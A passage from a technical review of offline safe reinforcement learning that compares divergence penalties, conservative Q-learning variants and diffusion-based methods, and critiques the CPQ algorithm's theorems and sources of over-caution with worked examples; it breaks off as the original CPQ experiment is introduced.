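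Several groups have worked on the optimization separately. Liu and colleagues' PID rule is meant to damp the swings. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the Lagrangian but updates $\lambda$ with an online optimization algorithm, which calls a complete offline reinforcement learning solver once per round. An earlier method by Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) needed two solver calls per round, plus four calls to estimate the value of policies from the data. The 2025 paper argues that errors in those estimates can build up exponentially over the rounds. Zheng and colleagues change the objective as well as the training, because they consider reward, safety and closeness to the data "potentially conflicting objectives" that are hard to balance in one optimization.

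An experiment could separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. If bias lowers the reward, raising $\xi$, the policy's permitted distance from the data, with the same optimizer should increase reward while the true cost stays under the limit, as it does in the table. If instability lowers the reward, a better rule for $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ should recover it with $\xi$ held fixed. The 2021 comparison tests complete algorithms that differ in both objective and optimizer, so it cannot show how much of the baselines' poor performance comes from each cause.

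## Would a different divergence penalty remove the over-caution?

Raising $\xi$ loosens the divergence limit for every action, including actions that the data barely cover. A different divergence measure can instead lower the penalty for rare but good actions while keeping it high for actions absent from the data. This recovers some lost reward when the dataset mixes good and bad behavior. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks without a cost, and with a looser penalty the method relies more heavily on the cost critic.

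### What each penalty forbids

Suppose that a policy always takes the same action in some state, and that this action makes up a share $w$ of the data there. Its penalty depends on the choice of divergence:

| Share $w$ | KL | Chi-squared | Jensen–Shannon | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 19 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.69 | forbidden |

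KL and chi-squared penalize a policy for changing how often it takes each action, so both grow large when the policy favors actions that are rare in the data. A support constraint allows any recorded action without penalty and rules out the rest. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the learned policy and the policy that produced the data with their average, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. It penalizes rare actions only mildly, but it penalizes actions that never appear in the data only slightly more.

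Because MMD depends on the distance between actions, it can rate an action nobody took as closer to the data than one that many people took when the data form separate clusters. Suppose half the recorded drivers steer to $-1$ to avoid an obstacle and half to $+1$, and the kernel is $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. A policy that always steers to $+1$ has a squared MMD of 0.43 from the data. A policy that always steers to 0, straight at the obstacle, has a squared MMD of 0.35, although no driver did that. *BRAC+* (2021) reports a failure of this kind. On half-cheetah and walker data that mixed a mediocre controller with an expert one, a method with an MMD penalty did no better than plain imitation, while the same method with KL did much better. This weakens the case for using MMD as a stand-in for a support constraint, as Kumar and colleagues did in BEAR.

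Where the penalty is applied also matters. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes a penalty applied only to the policy from one included in the value function. The second kind also lowers an action's value to reflect how far the policy will diverge later in the run.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, has no explicit divergence term. The method, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains the reward critic to give lower values to actions that the policy favors and higher values to actions in the data. With $y$ for the usual Bellman target, the critic minimizes

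$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \sum_a \pi_\beta(a)Q(a)\Big) + \tfrac12\sum_a \pi_\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)^2$$

in each state. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\Big).$$

Under mild conditions, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on the true value. But the correction depends on the same ratio of frequencies as KL does, so moving the penalty from the policy to the critic doesn't remove frequency matching. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the correction, averaged over the policy's actions, equals $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence. In the earlier three-action example, the best policy takes the rare action 90% of the time, compared with 5% in the data, so CQL would subtract $17\alpha$ from that action's value.

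### Why mixed data make frequency matching costly

When a single good controller produced the data, a policy can match its action frequencies and lose little reward. Now suppose ten controllers contributed equally, each acts differently, and only one is good. A policy that copies the good one has a KL divergence from the data of $\log 10$, about 2.3, and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Adding more bad controllers raises both penalties, although the good controller's actions are as good as before. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect on simulated walker and half-cheetah data that mixed expert and random behavior, where CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

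The damage is worse when the controllers agree in some states and disagree in others. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call such data heteroskedastic and illustrate the problem with a maze. Nearly all recorded steps in the maze's narrow corridors lead toward the goal, and a wrong step there hits a wall. The recorded steps go in all directions in the wide rooms. CQL and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions with exponential weights, copied the aimless steps in the rooms and got stuck. With a weaker penalty, they hit the walls in the corridors.

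No single penalty weight $\alpha$ works in such a maze, as the closed-form KL solution shows. Suppose the data show each of four directions equally often in a room, and the correct one is worth 1 more than the others. With an $\alpha$ of about 0.3, the policy takes the correct direction 90% of the time. In the corridor, suppose 1% of the recorded steps hit the wall, and the critic wrongly values hitting the wall at 2 more than going forward. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the policy then hits the wall 89% of the time. Cutting that to 2% takes an $\alpha$ of about 2.8, but the policy in the room then picks the correct direction only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A support rule that admits only actions with at least a 5% share of the recorded steps in each place would allow the correct choice in both.

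Singh and colleagues measure the problem by how much the divergence varies between states:

$$C_{\mathrm{diff}}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are states that the policy visits, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of the data from state $s$. There is a proven upper limit on how far a frequency-matching method can improve on the behavior policy if it must also guarantee not to do much worse. A larger $C_{\mathrm{diff}}$ requires a larger $\alpha$, which lowers this limit, even with the best possible $\alpha$. The guarantee applies to reward, not to a cost limit.

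The proposed remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL by training an extra model to find recorded actions with low estimated value. The critic then lowers the values of those actions along with the ones the policy favors, which offsets CQL's tendency to raise the value of every action in the data. The ratio $\pi/\pi_\beta$ remains in the formula at half its former weight, so ReDS softens frequency matching but is not quite a support constraint.

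ReDS solved the maze in 80% of attempts. In a harder maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, Singh and colleagues collected data whose randomness varied from place to place. ReDS scored 73 in the medium maze and 53 in the large one, while CQL scored 55 and 42. On data that favored particular routes in particular places, ReDS and CQL were about equal in the medium maze (74 and 73), but ReDS did worse in the large one (45 against CQL's 50). BEAR scored zero on all four datasets, so an approximate support constraint does not guarantee good results. For every method, the researchers picked the best version by running candidates in the simulator, which a safe offline learner could not do.

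Frequency matching does much less harm when behavior is about equally variable across states. Singh and colleagues found this in the maze datasets of D4RL, the standard benchmark for offline learning without costs. The standard deviation of the divergence across states was about 2 there, compared with 9 and 18 in their own datasets. They expect the same of D4RL's robot data, which often mix data from two trained controllers, as the robot data of Xu and colleagues do. Uneven variability may therefore explain less of the 2021 baselines' lost reward than the maze suggests.

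### Newer penalties tested on reward alone

Three recent designs try to loosen the penalty selectively. Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, join two convex functions into one divergence. One applies where the policy uses a state and action less than some threshold multiple of their frequency in the data, and the other where it uses them more. Each has its own weight, which the method sets during training. It takes the cosine similarity $c$ between two lists of numbers, the probabilities that an imitation policy gives the recorded actions and the exponentials of their estimated advantages. The weights are

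$$\alpha_+ = \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \alpha_- = \frac{1}{1-c}.$$

The penalty on overuse has a weight of 1.25 when $c = 0.8$ and 5 when $c = 0.2$, so the method is lenient when the critic agrees with the data and strict when it disagrees. It is equally strict whether they disagree because the critic is wrong, which justifies caution, or because the data rarely show the best action, in which case strictness causes over-caution.

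Wang and colleagues built datasets from two, four and ten controllers of differing skill and also used some existing datasets. Using the new divergence in OptiDICE, an existing algorithm, improved the score on 17 of 22 datasets. The score rose from 15.9 to 47.0 on half-cheetah data from four controllers but fell from 45.2 to 40.8 on hopper data from two. Across the six tasks with new datasets, the average gain was about 5 points with two controllers, 15 with four and 4 with ten. If the design worked mainly by relieving the conflict between controllers, the gain should have been largest with ten. A version modeled on implicit Q-learning scored within 5 points of that algorithm on 18 of the 22 datasets.

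*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces KL with divergences that treat the two policies alike, such as Jensen–Shannon. In its example, one action makes up 98% of the data and has a value of 0, while the other makes up 2% and has a value of 0.6. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the KL solution takes the better action 6.3% of the time, and the Jensen–Shannon solution takes it 90.5% of the time. At that weight, the penalty for switching entirely to the better action is 1.96 under KL, more than the 0.6 it could gain, but only 0.32 under Jensen–Shannon.

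The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues tested keeps little of this leniency. The Jensen–Shannon problem has no closed-form solution, so they expand the divergence as a series and define the target policy using only the second-order term, which is a chi-squared penalty. In the two-action example, this penalty would give the better action a probability of about 0.11, much closer to the KL result than to the exact Jensen–Shannon one. Higher-order terms enter only when the algorithm fits a policy network to the target. The algorithm did well on D4RL, scoring 174 on one hand-manipulation task against 152 for ReBRAC, a strong baseline. But they tuned its settings and ran the locomotion baselines with published settings, so the result is weak evidence that symmetry itself reduces over-caution.

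The truncated solution multiplies each action's share of the data by a factor that can reach zero, so it never takes an unrecorded action and can drop a bad recorded one completely.

*Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which data from several controllers pulls the policy toward an average action that none of them chose. The method weights each recorded action by the inverse of its squared distance from the policy's current action, then pulls the policy toward a weighted geometric median of the nearby actions. In the steering example, a policy currently at 0.8 would give the action at $+1$ about 80 times the weight of the one at $-1$, so the target would be $+1$, whereas a plain average of the data would be 0. The method had the best score on five of nine D4RL tasks. It scored 101.1 on half-cheetah data from a mediocre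 and an expert controller, against 95.6 for the next best method, but 89.9 on one hopper dataset, against 100.3 for another method.

None of these three designs was tested with a cost limit. Some of their advantages should carry over if $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ replaces the reward estimate. A rare safe action would need a smaller advantage to displace a common one. A rule that can set probabilities to zero could also eliminate an unsafe action, which a KL penalty cannot do at any finite weight. A true support constraint would remove the 2021 conflict between cost and divergence wherever the data include a safe action, however many unsafe ones surround it. The adaptive rules carry over less well. Chen and colleagues' target depends on distance, so a policy near a cluster of unsafe actions would be drawn further into it unless the cost critic's effect were strong enough to prevent this.

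### Versions that include a cost

In *Don't Trade Off Safety*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) keep the KL penalty and improve the model of the data. Their method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to reproduce the recorded actions. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. DRCORL then trains a simpler and faster policy with a KL penalty toward that model. A better model helps with mixed data because a single bell curve fitted to steering angles of $-1$ and $+1$ peaks at 0, whereas a diffusion model can represent both clusters.

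DRCORL also changes the optimization. When estimated cost is clearly below the limit, it only improves reward, and when estimated cost is clearly above the limit, it only reduces cost. In between, it combines the reward gradient and the cost-reducing gradient. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other and averages the results. For example, a reward gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a cost-reducing gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ become $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, which average to $(0.32, 0.64)$, and a small step in that direction improves both objectives.

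The preprint of this work, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, compares methods on four tasks in which robots must run fast under a speed limit. Rewards are scaled by the range in the dataset, and a normalized cost of at most 1 is safe:

| Task | DRCORL reward (cost) | BCQ-Lagrangian reward (cost) | BEAR-Lagrangian reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 (0.89) | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) |
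| Half-cheetah | 0.86 (0.00) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.95 (104.45) |
| Hopper | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.26 (124.05) |
| Walker | 0.74 (0.30) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.76 (0.80) |

DRCORL was safe on all four, and the older methods mostly failed by breaking the limit. On the walker, both older methods were safe and earned slightly more, so DRCORL was over-cautious there.

The form of the penalty stayed the same, which suggests that the gain comes from the data model, the gradient rule and more pessimistic cost estimates. Loosening the penalty during training also contributed. The penalty has weight $1/\beta$, and the preprint compares three schedules for $\beta$ over training epochs $t$. Gradual loosening, with $\beta = 0.01\sqrt{t}$, gave the best reward. A constant $\beta$ of 0.02 and the much faster schedule $\beta = 0.01t + 0.04$ both did worse.

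Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, make the diffusion model itself the policy. Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, minimizes

$$L_d - \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ Q_c^{\max}-\kappa)\big],$$

where $L_d$ is an imitation loss and $Q_c^{\max}$ is the larger of two cost critics' estimates. An action incurs no cost penalty until its estimated cost exceeds the threshold $\kappa$. The imitation loss has a fixed weight, so any improvement again comes from a better model of the data and from the treatment of cost, not from a looser penalty.

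On each of 12 tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Safe Diffusion Q-learning's cost was less than half the limit, but on six of them another safe method earned more reward. The clearest case is a task in which a simulated car must drive fast. Imitating only the safe recordings earned a reward of 0.96 at a cost of 0.01, while Safe Diffusion Q-learning earned 0.73 at a cost of 0.20. Both learned from the same dataset, so Safe Diffusion Q-learning was over-cautious by at least 0.23. An expressive model of the data evidently does not prevent over-caution by itself.

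*OSIL* comes closest to a penalty that loosens according to cost. It learns without reward or cost labels, from a large set of high-reward trajectories and a small set that someone has marked as undesirable. A learned cost model scores the undesirable ones higher. The policy then minimizes an imitation loss plus $\alpha$ times its estimated future cost, with

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\operatorname{mean}\big[\exp\big(Q_c(s_0,a_0) - Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)\big]},$$

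where $s_0$ and $a_0$ are recorded starting states and actions. If the policy's actions cost 1 more than the recorded ones, $\alpha$ becomes $2.7\bar\alpha$, and if they cost 1 less, it becomes $0.37\bar\alpha$. The imitation term has a fixed weight, so raising $\alpha$ loosens it in relative terms.

This rule compares the policy with the data and does not use the cost limit. If the recorded behavior is unsafe, a policy that copies it gets only the baseline weight. A policy already well within the limit is still penalized for cost. The imitation loss also penalizes dropping any recorded action. In a state where half the recorded actions are unsafe and have a cost 1 higher than the rest, $\alpha$ must be about 50 for the exact solution to cut the unsafe actions' share to 1%. With the KL penalty of the previous section, the equivalent ratio was 4.6.

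Even so, on six tasks *OSIL* reached costs close to those of a method with full reward and cost labels, without losing much reward. Its gain comes from the learned cost model and this relative loosening. But it learns to earn reward only through imitation, so it needs many high-reward trajectories and has no way to seek out a rare action that earns more.

### The case for keeping the penalty tight

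A looser penalty leaves more room for critic errors, and *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* explains why these errors matter more for cost than for reward. A reward critic can lead to the right choice as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if all its values are wrong, but a cost critic's values must also be accurate because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit.

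Underestimates also get worse when the policy has more actions to choose from. Suppose every action has a true cost of 30, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, the expected estimate is about 27 with two actions, 22 with ten and 17 with a hundred. These low estimates make the policy look safer than it is, so the multiplier falls and the policy takes more risk. To counter this, DRCORL trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to the average estimate, which gives up some of the reward that looser constraints might gain.

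Staying close to the data does not guarantee safety either. The same preprint proves that the learned policy's cost exceeds the behavior policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the KL divergence in both directions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum cost of 1 per step and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that amount is at least 1,400. The total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative here. The bound also limits only the increase over the behavior policy's cost, which may already be over the limit.

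Like KL, a support constraint ignores how much evidence there is for each action. Suppose an action causes a collision one time in ten. A support constraint allows it whether the data contain it once or 30 times. With one example, there is a 90% chance that the data show no collision, and the critic may learn that the action is harmless. With 30 examples, that chance is only 4%.

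## Does treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe solve the problem?

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the cost limit, so that a single rule keeps the policy both safe and close to the data without a divergence penalty. Xu and colleagues proposed it to replace the combined method they had criticized. CPQ can free the policy from matching the data's action frequencies, but it is over-cautious for other reasons, and its safety still depends on the cost critic being right.

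### One filter in place of two constraints

CPQ starts by training a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. An encoder turns each state and action into a bell-shaped distribution $q(z \mid s,a)$ over a short code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into the action. Training also pulls the codes toward a standard normal distribution. Xu and colleagues reason that common actions get codes that are likely under that distribution, so CPQ flags an action as out-of-distribution when

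$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s,a),\ \mathcal{N}(0,1)\big) \ge d.$$

At each training step, CPQ draws ten actions from the current policy in every state of the batch and runs them through the encoder. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of the flagged ones. The cost critic then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

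where $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c$ is the usual Bellman target. The second term pushes up the estimated cost of flagged actions. Its weight $\alpha$ rises while their average estimate is below 1.5 times the limit, which is 45 for a limit of 30, and falls once the average is higher.

The reward critic counts an action in the next state only if its estimated cost is within the limit:

$$y_r = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_r(s',a')\,\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a') \le l).$$

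Here $y_r$ is the training target for $Q_r(s,a)$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The policy uses the same filter:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s,a) \le l)\,Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose the policy chooses equally often among three torques, with estimated rewards of 100, 150 and 400 and estimated costs of 20, 28 and 45. If the cost limit is 30, the third torque's reward counts as zero. The average future reward is then $(100+150+0)/3$, about 83, and the policy shifts toward the second torque.

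The filter uses only whether a cost estimate is above or below the limit. A Lagrange multiplier would use the size of the estimate, which CPQ inflates on purpose. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that updating the policy with a multiplier and this "distorted" cost critic did not work well.

In the earlier three-action example, the plain action earns a reward of 1, the costly one earns 3 at a cost of 1, and the rare one, which makes up 5% of the data, earns 2.5 at no cost. If the detector accepts the rare action, CPQ excludes the costly one and always takes the rare one, for a reward of 2.5. The best possible reward is 2.55, and the combined method with a KL limit of 1 nat earns 2.00. But if the detector flags the rare action, CPQ can take only the plain one and earns 1, less than imitating the safe data would. Xu and colleagues write that the density of the data does not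 restrict CPQ, which is true only if the detector accepts rare actions.

### Theorem 1 and its repair

Xu and colleagues prove that the extra term lifts flagged actions over the limit. They assume that the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and they ignore sampling error. In one state, the part of the objective that involves $Q_c(a)$ is $\pi_\beta(a)(Q_c(a)-y)^2 - \alpha\,\nu(a)\,Q_c(a)$, where $y$ is the Bellman target. Setting the derivative to zero gives

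$$Q_c(a) = y + \frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}.$$

Each flagged action therefore gets a surcharge, which is larger the rarer the action is in the data. Surcharges on later actions enter through the target $y$. Adding them all up gives the theorem's formula:

$$\hat Q_c = Q_c + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\left[\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}\right].$$

Here $\hat Q_c$ is the learned cost, $Q_c$ is the true cost, and $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state–action pairs under the policy.

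The theorem then says how large $\alpha$ must be. It covers actions for which $\pi_\beta/\nu \le \epsilon$, and its condition is $\alpha \ge 2\epsilon\max\,(l-Q_c)(I-\gamma P^\pi)$, or zero if that is larger. To justify this step, Xu and colleagues state that $I-\gamma P^\pi$ has only non-negative entries, which is false. If two state–action pairs always lead to each other, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\gamma\\ -\gamma & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

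*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* correctly notes in a very similar proof that the inverse is the matrix with non-negative entries. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) repeat the false statement for a related method in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*.

The mistake can make $\alpha$ far too small. The natural reading of the condition applies the matrix to the vector $l-Q_c$, which gives $(1-\gamma)l - c$. Suppose a flagged action has no cost and leads only to familiar, cost-free behavior. With $l=30$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the condition requires $\alpha = 2\times0.05\times0.3 = 0.03$. If $\nu/\pi_\beta$ is 20, the surcharge is $0.015\times20 = 0.3$, so the critic estimates the action's cost at 0.3 and the action easily passes the filter.

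A simple repair is to require

$$\alpha \ge 2\epsilon\,\max\,(l-Q_c),$$

with the maximum over flagged actions, or zero if that is larger. The inverse can be written as $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$, and every term is non-negative. The increase at a flagged action is therefore at least its own surcharge, which is at least $\alpha/(2\epsilon)$ and hence at least $l-Q_c$. In the example, the repaired condition gives $\alpha=3$ and raises the estimate to 30. The weight must be slightly larger in practice, because the filter accepts a cost exactly equal to the limit. True costs are never negative, so any $\alpha$ above $2\epsilon l$ works without knowledge of $Q_c$.

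Even the repaired theorem does not cover actions that never appear in the data, because it assumes that every flagged action has some probability under the behavior policy. Estimates for these unseen actions are the least reliable. In a table, nothing would limit their cost estimates, which would keep rising as long as $\alpha$ is positive. In a neural network, an unseen action shares parameters with recorded ones, so its estimate depends on how the network generalizes.

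Another problem is that the automatic rule for $\alpha$ controls only the average estimated cost of flagged actions. Suppose the cost limit is 30 and two flagged actions have estimated costs of 70 and 20. Their average of 45 can satisfy the rule, even though the second action is still within the limit and so passes as safe.

### Inflated cost spreads to familiar actions

Xu and colleagues expect a suitable $\alpha$ to raise the costs of unfamiliar actions and "keep them unchanged for in-distribution actions". Their own formula shows otherwise. For a familiar action that CPQ never flags, the overestimate is

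$$\hat Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,a) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\right].$$

An action's estimated total cost includes the penalties for any flagged, unfamiliar actions the policy might take later. A familiar action therefore gets a high estimate if the policy sometimes does something unfamiliar afterwards.

Even a small chance of an unfamiliar action has a large effect over a long run. Suppose that every action really costs 0.2 per step, so that with $\gamma=0.99$ the true future cost is 20, well within the limit of 30. The policy takes a flagged action 1% of the time, and CPQ holds the estimated cost of flagged actions at 45. The estimate $x$ for familiar actions then satisfies

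$$x = 0.2 + 0.99\,(0.99\,x + 0.01\times45),$$

which gives $x \approx 32.4$. Every familiar action now fails the filter, although all of them are safe. With a discount factor of 0.995, which Xu and colleagues used, and a cost of 0.1 per step, the true future cost is again 20 and the estimate is 36.6.

The filter is meant to stop the policy from taking flagged actions, which would remove the inflation. It works as long as some familiar action passes, because that action then scores better than the flagged ones. But once every action in a state fails, they all score zero and the objective doesn't favor any of them. The 1% chance of an unfamiliar action can then persist, which keeps the estimated costs of the familiar actions above the limit. A neural network may still become less likely to take the unfamiliar action because of what it learns in other states.

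*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem in a method that classifies states as safe or unsafe. If the method wrongly rejects one state, the states leading to it lose a safe continuation, and the method may then reject them too. As a safeguard, it classifies a state as safe if the recordings show a long enough stretch without violations from there. Removing the safeguard lowered the average reward on eight robot tasks and raised the cost. CPQ has no such safeguard, so its critic can assign high costs to actions from a recorded run even if that run had low cost.

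### False alarms from the detector

Familiar actions also receive the added cost directly when the detector mistakes them for unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues noticed that CPQ's cost was sometimes below the limit and attributed this to the detector flagging actions that were in the data.

One likely reason is that the KL score measures two things at once. For a code with one dimension, mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

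$$\tfrac12\big(m^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big).$$

A code with $m=2$ and $\sigma=1$ is unusual and scores 2.0, but a code with $m=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$ scores 1.8 even though it lies at the center. The action with the second code may be very common, and it scores high only because the encoder describes it precisely. The reverse error is also possible, because the encoder had no training on actions outside the data. It may give one of them an ordinary code, and CPQ would then rely on an extrapolated cost.

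The choice of threshold makes false alarms common. Xu and colleagues set $d$ at the 50th, 75th or 99th percentile of the scores in the dataset, and report in the workshop version of their paper that the 75th worked best. A quarter of the recorded actions score above that threshold, so a policy that exactly reproduced the recorded behavior would have about a quarter of its actions flagged. In the example with a true future cost of 20, the estimate for the unflagged actions would then be 44.

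The policy can avoid this by giving up the quarter of the data with the highest scores. To the extent that the scores track rarity, those are the rarest actions, so CPQ brings back some of the frequency matching it was meant to remove. A threshold at the 99th percentile would keep nearly all of these actions, but it did worse in the experiments. Xu and colleagues suggest that this looser threshold allowed too many unfamiliar actions.

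Tao and colleagues instead pass each state-action pair through the autoencoder and flag it if the output differs too much from the input, for instance by more than it does for 95% of the training data. That threshold would flag about 5% of the recorded pairs rather than 25%. The extra cost on flagged actions still spreads backward to earlier steps, whatever test is used.

### An average limit enforced in every state

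CPQ would be over-cautious even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar actions and exact costs. The owner's problem limits the expected total cost of a run, but CPQ's filter applies the same limit to the future cost of each action in each state.

Suppose a robot's route depends on the weather. On 80% of days it takes an easy route, which earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 10. On the other 20% it takes a hard route, where it can go fast for a reward of 100 at a cost of 50, or slowly for a reward of 20 at a cost of 20. The limit on average cost is 30.

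| Choice on the hard route | Average reward | Average cost | Passes CPQ's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 28 | 18 | No |
| Slow | 12 | 12 | Yes |

Going fast is well within the limit of 30 on average, but once the robot is on the hard route, going fast has a future cost of 50. CPQ therefore goes slowly and loses 16 of the 28 units of reward available. If the recordings contain both speeds, the whole loss is due to over-caution.

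The later checks add nothing to safety when the critic is exact. At the start of a run, the future cost is the total cost, so a check there is enough to enforce the average limit, and checks in later states can only remove options. Later checks would make sense if the owner wanted to limit expected future cost from every state, but that is a stricter problem than the one Xu and colleagues set out to solve.

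The same filter can also cause CPQ to exceed the cost limit. If the two options on the hard route instead cost 40 and 400, both fail the filter and score zero, so CPQ does not favor the lower-cost one. The average cost would be 16 with that option and 88 with the other. A Lagrange multiplier would favor the option that costs 40 because its penalty grows with cost.

### When zero is not a low value

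CPQ replaces the value of an excluded action with zero. This is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. Suppose instead that a robot gets a reward of $-1$ for every step until it reaches its goal. A safe route of 20 steps has a discounted value of about $-18$. An excluded action has a value of zero, so the policy chooses it over the safe route.

The usual remedy is to add a constant to every reward. This raises every policy's value equally in a task that never ends, so their order stays the same, but it can change which policy is best in a task that ends at the goal. For example, adding 1 per step would make the reward for every step before the goal zero, so the robot would gain nothing by getting there sooner.

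Tao and colleagues calculate how low the value of an unsafe action must be. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and suppose that a bad action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. In the worst case, the agent earns $r_{\max}$ until then, while a safe agent earns $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe choice still looks better if the reward from the unsafe state onward is below

$$r_{\max} - \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}.$$

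With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, this ceiling is about $-0.11$, so zero may be too high even when all rewards are non-negative. But the proof treats the ceiling as a reward per step, while the algorithm applies it to the critic's estimate, which is a total over all future steps. The equivalent ceiling on that total is $-0.11/(1-0.99)$, or about $-11$. Such a low ceiling is less necessary for CPQ than the formula implies, because its cost critic can also exclude the earlier actions that lead to the unsafe state.

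### What Theorem 2 bounds

Xu and colleagues' other theorem concerns the learned policy. It states that, in the limit of many iterations,

$$\hat V_c \le l \qquad\text{and}\qquad |V_r^*-\hat V_r| \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{g}\right)\sqrt\delta.$$

$\hat V_c$ and $\hat V_r$ are the learned policy's estimated cost and reward, and $V_r^*$ is the reward of the best safe policy that can be learned from the data. The mean squared error of a single critic update is at most $\delta$, and $g$ is the smallest share of the data held by any state the policy visits.

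The filter lets the policy choose only actions with $\hat Q_c \le l$, so it limits the estimated cost. In the setting of Theorem 1, the estimate is never below the true cost, because surcharges are never negative, so the true cost is within the limit too. This argument fails once the critic makes errors on familiar actions. Guo and colleagues point out that learning from fixed data can lead to underestimated costs and that Bellman updates can make the bias accumulate. The cost bound also requires at least one action in every state to pass the filter, a condition the hard route, with its costs of 40 and 400, does not meet.

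The reward bound is too loose to be informative in practice. Even without the term in $\epsilon$, a discount factor of 0.995 makes the right-hand side about 2.3 million times $\sqrt\delta$. If the largest reward per step is 1, no policy can earn more than 200 in total, so the bound is informative only if $\sqrt\delta$, the typical error of an update, is below about 0.00009.

The workshop version gives the full proof, which has two larger problems. First, it assumes that every action of the best safe policy passes the filter. In the weather example, the best safe policy violates this assumption because it goes fast on the hard route. So does any policy whose familiar actions have inflated costs or whose rare actions set off the detector. Because the proof assumes away these causes of over-caution, the theorem cannot show that CPQ avoids them.

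The other problem is in a supporting result about how far the policy's states can drift from the recorded ones. The result is stated with a term proportional to $\epsilon$, but its proof gives $1-\epsilon$. The proof's version is more plausible, because a smaller $\epsilon$ lets the policy depart further from the data, which should increase the drift. With this correction, $\sqrt\epsilon$ in the reward bound becomes $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$. Xu and colleagues say that tuning the threshold $d$ can make the term in $\epsilon$ small, but since $g$ is at most 1, the corrected term is at least 0.97 when $\epsilon=0.05$, compared with only 0.07 for the remaining term.

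### The original experiment

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker, three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They used the half-safe, half-unsafe torque data described earlier, with its limit of 30. They trained each method for 500,000 steps and regularly tested it on ten runs.

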